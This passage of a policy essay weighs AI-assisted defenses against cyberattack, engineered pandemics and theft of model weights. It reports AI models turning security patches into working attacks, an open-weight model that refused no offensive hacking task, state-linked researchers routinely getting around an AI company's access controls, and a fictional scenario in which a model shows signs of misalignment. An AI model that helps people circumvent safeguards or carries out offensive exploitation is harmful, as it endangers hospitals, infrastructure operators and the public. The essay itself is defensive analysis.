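Some defenses can work without full adoption. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades even though only 60% of people take basic precautions, because filters have already cut transmission so much. To speed up adoption, he suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hijacks it and causes a catastrophe. Hospitals and power companies would then have a strong reason to install security fixes.

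He found one criticism of his first essay especially compelling, which was that if superintelligence is only a few years away, people will have to slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones. For that case he proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, which would make it hard to exempt a favored company or army.

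With short timelines, Buterin's plan depends on an international pause, which requires the kind of cooperation that d/acc was supposed to make unnecessary. He also expects the pause to be temporary. Something that requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and by then people will need defenses that work without the pause.

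## If misuse comes first: finding and fixing software flaws

A planner who expects a crippling cyberattack before any other danger can immediately put AI labor to work finding software flaws, which is among the tasks it does best. In 2026 several companies had agents search the software that banks, browsers and websites depend on, and the agents found flaws far faster than anyone could repair them.

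### From a flaw to an installed fix

Five steps lead from a flaw to a safer computer:

1. Someone finds code that looks wrong.
2. Someone confirms that the flaw is real, usually by making a test copy of the program misbehave, and judges how serious it is.
3. A programmer writes a patch, a small change that removes the flaw.
4. The developers check that the patch works and breaks nothing else, then release it.
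5. Everyone who runs the software installs the new version.

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can handle the first four steps itself. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the finder usually reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, so users have time to update.

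From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how much of this work machines could do alone. The systematic study *SoK* (2026) describes how teams built autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. The organizers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results.

In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA announced higher success rates of 86% and 68%, apparently because it divided the same counts by the final's 63 challenges instead of the 70 flaws. For the semifinal a year earlier, it had announced rates of 37% and 25%. The final cost $359,000 in computing and model use for 54 million lines of code, or less than a cent a line.

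The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports 11 patches for them, and DARPA's slides show that all 11 were for Java. Much of the internet's basic software is written in C, so the lack of any C patches was a serious gap, though six flaws are a small sample and these systems are now old. In a follow-up contest with $1.4 million in prizes, the finalists had found 83 flaws in important software by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

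### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). It gave about 50 organizations a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before.

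Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first reporting and patching figures in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
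| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers released about 23 patches a week while Anthropic sent them about 150 new reports a week. At that pace, the 4,458 reports still without a patch in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. The backlog is clearly growing, though these figures overstate it somewhat because some reports are mistaken, maintainers will choose not to fix others, and they sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it.

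People are the bottleneck at several points. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws and judged 94% of those to be real. They had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after this review. Others had already reported some of the remaining flaws, but Anthropic says that limited capacity is also holding back reports of real ones. It sent another 3,225 reports without independent review, which saves its reviewers' time but takes more of the maintainers' time. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down.

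Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, compared with 45 minutes in DARPA's contest. The contest systems did not have to wait for a volunteer to read the report, agree on a solution and prepare a release. Even an agent that wrote perfect patches instantly would probably save only a small part of those two weeks.

Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker, publicly available model. That is about 30 times the weekly rate for the open-source flaws. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who owns the code. A funder worried about cyberattacks may therefore protect more people by paying maintainers than by paying for another scan.

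Outside checks also give reason for caution about the totals. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's figures with its detailed ledger in September. The headline count was 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202, fewer than the 247 entries Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can count the mismatches. If half the flaws are less urgent than Claude rates them, maintainers can't use its ratings to decide what to fix first.

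### How much a stronger model adds

Finding more flaws does not necessarily mean a model is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated skill at finding flaws from skill at exploiting them. On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

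The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of publicly recorded flaws of high or critical severity at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

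The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then produced five reports, only one of which identified a real security flaw, a minor one. Curl is among the most closely inspected programs in the world, so this is weak evidence about ordinary software. But it suggests that a group without access to the best model can still do useful work with commercially available models.

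Epoch AI thought the stronger model was better at defensive work mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better. Garrity's later comparison casts doubt on the claim that it ranks flaws better. Fewer false alarms would still be valuable, because an agent that can demonstrate a flaw in a test copy saves a person from checking whether the flaw exists. Because review is so scarce, that may matter more than finding additional flaws.

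### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026 the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a flaw that would let an attacker run programs on PHP servers without logging in. Calif was doing an audit that OpenAI was paying for under a program called Patch the Planet. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team at Google's security company Wiz independently found this flaw and a related one a few weeks later.

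Repairing PHP took much longer than finding the flaw. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that a small group kept the flaw secret for about ten weeks, and that the repair changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. On October 20, the day before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers appeared on forums. Calif then accidentally published a video of its demonstration. The next morning, the software supplier Chainguard published packages that already contained the fix.

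Cybersecurity agencies in Britain and the European Union advised organizations to take systems offline, and many websites were down until PHP released the patches on October 21. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote that the process was in some ways a model of cooperation but broke down at the decisive moment.

Attackers may not have needed the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that security companies saw the first attempts to use the flaws on October 17. Large-scale activity began shortly after the patches came out. Somebody outside the group had either heard early or found the flaws independently. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. OffSeq, an online threat listing, reports break-ins and millions of servers still exposed, but this is thin evidence for the scale of the damage. In December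 the industry was still debating whether it had overreacted, a question Irei (2026) discusses in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more reserved, saying it had used only generally available models and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. If so, attackers with the same knowledge and a subscription could have made the same discovery in August.

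The episode also makes the 90-day convention look risky. Two teams found the same flaw within weeks of each other, and Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. When rediscovery is this common, each extra week of secret repair gives attackers another chance to find the flaw. AI labor would have helped most here by shortening those ten weeks, drafting the changes and testing them against the enormous amount of existing PHP code.

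### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Glasswing and Patch the Planet apply the general case for defense by controlling who gets a capability first. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the clearest argument that this head start is worth having but can't last. Each new leading model costs more to train than the one before, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls so fast that a good laptop is often enough within a couple of years. Trying to permanently stop a dangerous skill from spreading would therefore require monitoring more and more people, and would become less and less effective.

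Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer." During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can build the newest abilities into common security products, train the operators of power and water systems, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of openly available versions of a model. Better forecasting also gives defenders more time, because they can start preparing before the capability exists.

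The buffer for hacking is now quite short. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. Those networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of the gap between models than of how real attacks would go. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed model from February 2026. Because these estimates use different tests and models, the higher October figure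 is not evidence that the gap is widening again.

If Epoch AI's gap between closed and open models also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of equal ability would have been expected in October or November. By November 2, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Agents had enough time to find a great many flaws, but volunteers had far too little time to repair them. However, the institute warned that past gaps may not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

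Toner admits that the strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together. Delay can still help in that case, but only if the people who gain time can use it.

### Whether fixes spread faster than attacks

Anyone who compares the old code with the new can learn where a patched flaw was, so attackers may exploit it before users install the patch. AI has made attackers much faster at working backward from patches. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave Mythos Preview security patches newer than its training data. The model produced working attacks for eight of 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight attacks on flaws in the core of Windows, the slowest of which took 5.7 hours.

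Restricting Mythos does not prevent this. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the corrected code but had not yet sent the update to users, so even someone who installed every update immediately would have been exposed until it arrived.

Organizations can't install every patch on the day it comes out, because they often have to test whether it will crash their systems, and many updates require shutting a service down for a time. Suppose an average organization installs a patch 30 days after it becomes public. An attacker who needs 20 days to work out the flaw then has 10 days to use it. If AI cuts those 20 days to one, the attacker has 29 days, and the organization would have to install the patch within 11 days to get back to 10 days of exposure. Writing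 the patch faster doesn't shorten this exposure, because the attacker and the organization both start when the patch is released. It helps only against attackers who find the flaw independently.

On present evidence, attacks on newly patched flaws can spread faster than the patches. Agents could test updates against each organization's own systems, which would make it safer to install them quickly. Developers can also ship corrected code sooner after publishing it. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs for detecting intruders.

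### Who is left exposed

A powerful model limited to a few organizations also protects people who don't have access to it. When the Linux Foundation uses the model to repair a common component, every hospital that installs the update benefits. But a hospital may also run programs written by one small supplier, on equipment that nobody has updated for years. Neither the hospital nor the supplier is likely to get early access to the model.

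IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing at its launch as limited to "a few major technology companies." Anthropic soon widened it, adding about 150 organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access for defenders with few resources. Both steps help, but a hospital without security staff can do little with a list of 400 flaws.

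Some critics think restricting access no longer achieves much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models have nearly caught up with restricted ones. The freely available models also have weaker protections. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

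Uren's point is a good reason not to rely on restriction for long, but a few months' head start is worth having where defenders can repair their own code quickly, as Mozilla did. Releasing the model to everyone on the first day would have given it to a small hospital and its attackers at the same time, and the attackers would almost certainly have learned to use it sooner. But early access for a few leaves others exposed when fixes to shared software reach them late or never. Anyone running such a program should therefore judge it by how many fixes are installed, starting with the systems whose failure could end the window, such as power and communications. The November total of 37,966 possible flaws does not show whether those systems are safer.

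### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers could avoid part of this race by making certain mistakes impossible. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory meant for it. The language C allows these errors, while newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Both PHP flaws were memory errors, as were about two thirds of the roughly 95 flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in November that had public CVE records (the standard catalog entries for security flaws).

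Rewriting old C programs in Rust has usually cost too much, but the work suits AI agents well because they can run the old and new versions on millions of the same inputs and look for differences. Testing may still miss a difference that only a rare input would reveal, and programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections when they need direct control of memory. Anthropic's list includes a memory error in Firecracker, a Rust program that isolates customers from one another in Amazon's cloud.

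Translating software into a safer language also doesn't fix faulty logic. Mythos Preview found that wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, would accept forged certificates, which would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. A faithful translation of wolfSSL into Rust would have kept that flaw.

Formal verification can rule out both kinds of mistake. Engineers state exactly what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code always does it, while a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. It took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C, which is why few developers have done the same.

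AI that writes formal proofs could greatly reduce the work of proving that software meets its specification. It also eases the shortage of trustworthy review, because nobody has to trust the agent that wrote a proof if an independent checker accepts it. People must still decide what to prove. If their specification for a certificate check omits a rule, the software can be proven to meet the specification and still accept a forged certificate.

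Users would then have to replace software they have relied on for decades, which could take years. With a buffer of six or seven months, agents should first help confirm the flaws already in the queue, patch them and install the patches. Because the risk of cyberattack never passes, a growing share of the agents' work should later go to rewriting software and proving it correct, beginning with small components that many other programs depend on.

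## If misuse comes first: defenses against engineered pandemics

Protection against a pandemic consists mostly of physical things, such as masks, germicidal lamps and vaccine doses. AI agents can design some of these quickly, but people still have to test, make and deliver them. A planner who expects an engineered pandemic first therefore has more use for money and less use for AI labor than one who expects a cyberattack first.

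### Why biological misuse may come early

A biological attack is far cheaper to mount than to defend against. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. The United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine after September 11, 2001, while a researcher later made a related virus for about $100,000. Even if an attack cost ten times that much, the vaccine would have cost 1,000 times as much as the attack. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people already had the skills to assemble a virus. He thought the main obstacle was that nobody had yet identified one likely to start a new pandemic.

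AI could give more people those skills. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They worried most about AI helping less skilled attackers.

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the lab work of making a virus found little benefit, though it used models that are now old. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model this work, using a harmless virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Half could search the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without their safety filters.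 Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, but the AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the chance of finishing. Five novices succeeded with the internet alone, which is also worrying, although they had a fully equipped laboratory. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns against counting on the need for hands-on skill as a barrier, and cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success doesn't show how many others failed, but a single success might be enough to cause a pandemic.

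Newer models have led developers to tighten their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to help a skilled user with dangerous research, so safeguards mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company now restricts a wide range of biology questions that have both harmless and harmful uses.

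Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the company concluded that state-linked researchers of concern routinely get around its access controls, but it did not conclude that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. Nobody outside those projects knows whether they were meant to produce weapons.

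GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes other companies' tests hard to compare with Anthropic's. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead author of an August report from the research institute RAND, as saying that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Biological misuse of AI therefore seems less advanced than hacking, where attackers already use AI routinely. Planners may still have to prepare for biological misuse first, because defenses against it take longer to build.

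### Two plans for buying time

Esvelt proposes that governments first delay attacks by keeping dangerous information and DNA from people who might misuse them. Governments would also build systems to detect any new pathogen early, and defend people by preventing infection instead of treating it.

Snyder-Beattie's plan is a backup in case prevention fails, although most of his program's budget went to prevention. It has four parts: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. The first three provide time to get the fourth ready. He proposed a crash effort of about two and a half years, ending around the start of 2028. AI progress was one reason for the hurry.

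Neither relies on vaccines as the first line of defense. An attacker might design a pathogen to get around a known vaccine, whereas a good filter stops particles whatever they contain.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can buy custom DNA from companies. Some screen orders by comparing each one with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Esvelt estimated that secure screening of every order could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. At the time, though, buyers could easily find companies that presumably didn't screen. He wanted governments to require screening for all orders, and later for machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

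AI labor could improve the screening software. Researchers have warned that AI models can design sequences this software misses, and agents working for the screeners could look for such gaps and fix them. But better software achieves little while a refused customer can order elsewhere. Preventing this takes laws in many countries, and even universal screening would not stop a government that can make its own DNA.

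### Finding an unknown pathogen

Most disease tests look for known pathogens. Untargeted sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport, and software flags any sequence whose share is growing exponentially. Esvelt thought that the United States could cover all 328 ports of entry for under $1 billion a year. A basic global network at air traffic hubs might cost only tens of millions.

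In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd suggests pandemic monitoring as a job for AI agents. They could write the analysis software, sort false alarms from real ones and judge what an unfamiliar sequence might do. Someone still has to collect the samples and pay for the sequencing. Finding an outbreak when it is a tenth as common takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, which gains about ten days of warning if infections double every three days.

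Snyder-Beattie called this cost a weakness and did not expect wastewater sequencing to contain an outbreak. He valued it mainly as a defense against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed for years before it kills. HIV had circulated for well over 50 years before doctors discovered it.

### Masks and clean air

Snyder-Beattie's preferred mask is the elastomeric respirator, which is reusable and has replaceable filters. It removes about 99% of particles and can be stored for 20 years, and one set of filters lasts six months. Some models also filter exhaled air. If two people each wear one of these models, exposure falls by a factor of 100 times 100, or 10,000, which he thinks is enough to stop even measles.

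In a severe pandemic, many people could stay at home as long as others kept food, water, power and hospitals running. Esvelt estimated that these workers, along with police and critical manufacturing workers, make up just over 10% of the American population, or about 34 million people. Snyder-Beattie hoped, but was not sure, that manufacturers could get the price of a respirator down to $5. Respirators for all 34 million would cost $170 million at that price and $1.7 billion at $50 each. Esvelt wanted a better design, a comfortable powered respirator that works even when put on badly, but nobody had developed one yet.

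Agents could help design that respirator or find cheaper suppliers for the existing kind. But good masks are already on the market, and a country without a stockpile needs to order, manufacture and store them.

For buildings, Esvelt's main hope is ultraviolet light with a wavelength between 200 and 230 nanometers, which kills airborne germs but does not penetrate the outermost layer of the skin or eyes. In 2022, lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters. LEDs could be much cheaper, but only if engineers made them at least 50 times more efficient. AI labor might speed up that work.

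AI research labor can't replace the safety studies that standards bodies want before they allow stronger light. It also can't shorten the trial Esvelt proposed, in which employers would install lamps at many sites, switch them on at half of the sites and compare infections over a year.

Snyder-Beattie also mentioned propylene glycol, the chemical in theatrical fog, which kills airborne germs. He said the United States has enough to cover basically all its industrial floor space. His team had not yet tested many of these ideas, and he admitted that he had never worn a respirator for a full work week. Simple trials, such as wearing one for a week, are cheap and may be worth more at this stage than another round of design.

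### Vaccines and treatments

AI's most impressive biodefense results have been in design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets, including one from the Nipah virus, and succeeded with 14. Many medicines work by binding in this way. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound, depending on the setup, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. Each session lasted 24 or 48 hours with almost no human help, whereas a specialist would have needed weeks or months per target.

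The research institute Biohub reports that a binding molecule ready for preclinical work typically takes three to four years to develop, and that its own model can produce designs to test within days. These figures are for different stages, since the designs must still pass many tests before one is ready for preclinical work. Outside laboratories still needed weeks to check Claude's proteins, and Anthropic describes a strong binder as just the first step toward a drug.

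Faster design may matter more for treatments than for vaccines, because new antivirals and antibiotics take so long to design. Suppose designing one takes three years, and testing and manufacturing take two more. Instant design would cut the total from five years to two. That is a large gain, but the treatment would still arrive too late for a pandemic that spreads in months, unless other defenses had slowed the spread.

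### From detection to a protected population

Esvelt wrote in 2022 that scientists could design an effective vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. Testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution take up nearly all the remaining time. COVID vaccines took almost a year, and governments have set a goal of 100 days for the next pandemic.

Even 100 days can be too slow for a vaccine. The Omicron variant of COVID had infected a quarter of the US population 100 days after scientists sequenced it. In China, by Snyder-Beattie's figure, it infected about 80% of the population within six weeks, so a vaccine that took 100 days would have arrived eight weeks too late. If design takes one of the 100 days, making it instant would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.01, by Amdahl's law.

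An example shows where faster work would help. Suppose one person in a million is infected when monitoring detects a new virus, and infections double every three days. A vaccine is ready 100 days later, and everyone gets it that day, which is very optimistic. If nothing slowed it, the virus would reach nearly everyone by about day 60.

| What changes | Days from detection to vaccination | Share infected by then |
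|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | Nearly everyone |
| Vaccine design is instant | 99 | Nearly everyone |
| Masks and clean air slow doubling to six days | 100 | 10% |
| Slower doubling, and design is instant | 99 | 9% |
| Slower doubling, and detection comes ten days earlier | 100 | 1% |
| Slower doubling, and the steps after design take 30 days less | 70 | 0.3% |

Once masks and clean air have slowed the spread, saving a day spares about 1% of the population, or more than three million people in the United States. That is well worth having, but design takes only one day, so there is much more to gain from shortening the other 99.

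Preparation could remove some of the delays in making and testing vaccines. Esvelt recommended building rapid vaccine factories around the world and planning combined early trials that could start as soon as an outbreak does. AI agents could draft the trial plans now. They could also look for weak points in supply chains, since some COVID vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries.

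AI can also shorten some of the waiting. Anthropic gave Claude the raw measurements from a laboratory's routine quality check of a chemical compound. Claude analyzed them in under 25 minutes and closely matched the laboratory's results. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. The hands-on work took much less time than that, so most of the four days were probably spent waiting. A vaccine project may contain many such waits, but Anthropic attributes many delays in drug development to policy and operations.

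### Whether AI labor helps before the factories exist

Supporters of stockpiles and clean air say that these protect people against any pathogen. That is mostly true of pathogens that spread through the air, but less true of those that spread by touch or bodily fluids, since people can infect themselves while taking a mask off. Snyder-Beattie acknowledged that his plan might fail in a pandemic combined with nuclear war, and that cyberattacks or drones would make defense much harder. If a pathogen spreads without symptoms, people also won't know to wear their masks until someone detects it.

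Stockpiles may deter some attacks. The RAND report treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, according to Owens. Esvelt agreed that it could deter governments and extremists who want to make threats. He thought that people who simply want mass death would be deterred only if they saw that every attack available to them would fail.

AI agents could improve DNA screening and wastewater monitoring this year because much of the protection in both comes from software, although laws and sequencing budgets would limit the benefit. The claim that AI labor adds little until there is physical capacity is therefore wrong about these two defenses, but it is right about masks and lamps and largely right about vaccines.

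More AI labor on both sides could favor the attacker. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that a hostile AI needs to produce only a short piece of genetic code, while a defending AI has to get huge numbers of physical objects made. The defenders might therefore lose even with the smarter system, which is another reason to build physical defenses during the window.

Defenders may not have the best AI agents. In August 2026 Anthropic was still blocking biology research in its most capable model while it prepared an access program for scientists. The restriction is reasonable, since the same skills could help an attacker, but until researchers get access, vaccine and drug projects have to use weaker models. GovAI says developers have been less consistent about evaluating the risks of these access programs than the risks of ordinary releases.

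A government that waits to buy masks until trials show that AI helps novices would probably buy them too late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when companies already had better models. If the crash program takes another two and a half years, the models would have to be tested about three years before the danger arrived. Buying too early would be a much smaller mistake, because a respirator bought five years before anyone needs it still has three quarters of its shelf life left.

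## If weight theft comes first: securing the laboratories

AI agents can quickly make an AI company's own software harder to break into, and they can watch its networks and staff for signs of theft. That should stop many criminals and some insiders. Stopping a major state determined to get the weights also takes new chips, special buildings and carefully vetted staff, none of which is likely to be ready before 2028. A planner who expects weight theft first can give agents plenty of work this year, but has to start the slow projects at the same time.

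### How a theft could end the window

A company with the best model can use part of its lead for protective work. It can delay the next training run, have its agents study the current model, and still be ahead when it resumes training. If a rival steals the weights, the company loses most of that lead and may not dare to slow down. The rival also gets the AI research labor, and may use it with fewer precautions.

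Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He worried most that China would steal a model that can automate AI research just before such research speeds up sharply. China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and it and the United States would race ahead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave room for caution, such as an extra six months of alignment research, but a lead of one or two months would not.

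In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model built by a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and its competitors start three to nine months behind. After the theft, China stays two or three months behind for the rest of 2027. When OpenBrain finds signs that a later model is misaligned, the main argument against slowing down is that China is so close. In a related story from AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, spies inside the American companies tell the Chinese government what Agent-2 can do, and the government orders the theft. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the companies' security teams. These stories show how a theft could shorten the time for protective work even if nobody misuses the stolen model, but they are not evidence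 that a theft will happen.

When a theft shortens a company's lead, the company can lose a larger share of its AI labor than of its time, because AI labor is growing. For example, a company might plan to use a nine-month lead for protective work while its AI labor grows 25-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse projected. If a theft cuts the lead to two months, the company loses 78% of the time but 93% of the labor, since most of the labor would have come near the end.

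This assumes that the company would have spent its lead on protection. If it would have raced ahead anyway, the theft prevents much less protective work, though it still gives the model another, perhaps more careless, user.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to study how to prevent such thefts. It listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from exploiting an unknown software flaw to bribing an employee or getting a spy hired. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

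The study defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
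| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

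Even SL5 means only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because states hide their best methods, and many of the national security experts said that most of the most advanced state attacks never become public. A planner should therefore treat SL5 as a large improvement of uncertain size.

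Experts also disagreed heatedly about capping the data that can leave the machines holding the weights. Caps rely on weights being huge and ordinary answers being small. A two-terabyte model would take more than five years to leave through a connection limited to one gigabyte a day, but only 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day. Some experts thought caps were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would fail and severely harm it. Thieves could shorten the time by compressing the weights, or avoid needing the weights at all through distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers.

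### Where developers stand

AI companies' security levels (SLs) are not public, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI. The speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, and expected companies to move them into data centers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gave an older estimate that most companies were at SL2 or SL3 and that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

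Formal commitments were weak in 2025. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo, also the first author of the RAND study, blamed incentives, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if it pays for strong security while its competitors don't.

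The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, works with security engineers from leading AI companies. It aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This goal is indirect evidence that none of the leading companies is close to SL5 in 2026, since it would make little sense if any were.

In March 2026, the Task Force published a first draft of its standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would put a company's most sensitive research on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves," each inside a single building, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Only tested and cryptographically signed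 code could run in the enclaves. Agents could still write and run experiments, but in confined environments outside them. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times in the protected rooms, which would have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows.

This design might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because companies would have to use encrypted physical drives for large transfers between enclaves. RAND also found that companies need more research before they can serve a model to customers at SL5. A company could therefore isolate the model that does its internal research well before it could isolate the models it sells. That order suits a planner who wants to protect the window, since the research model would help a rival catch up the most.

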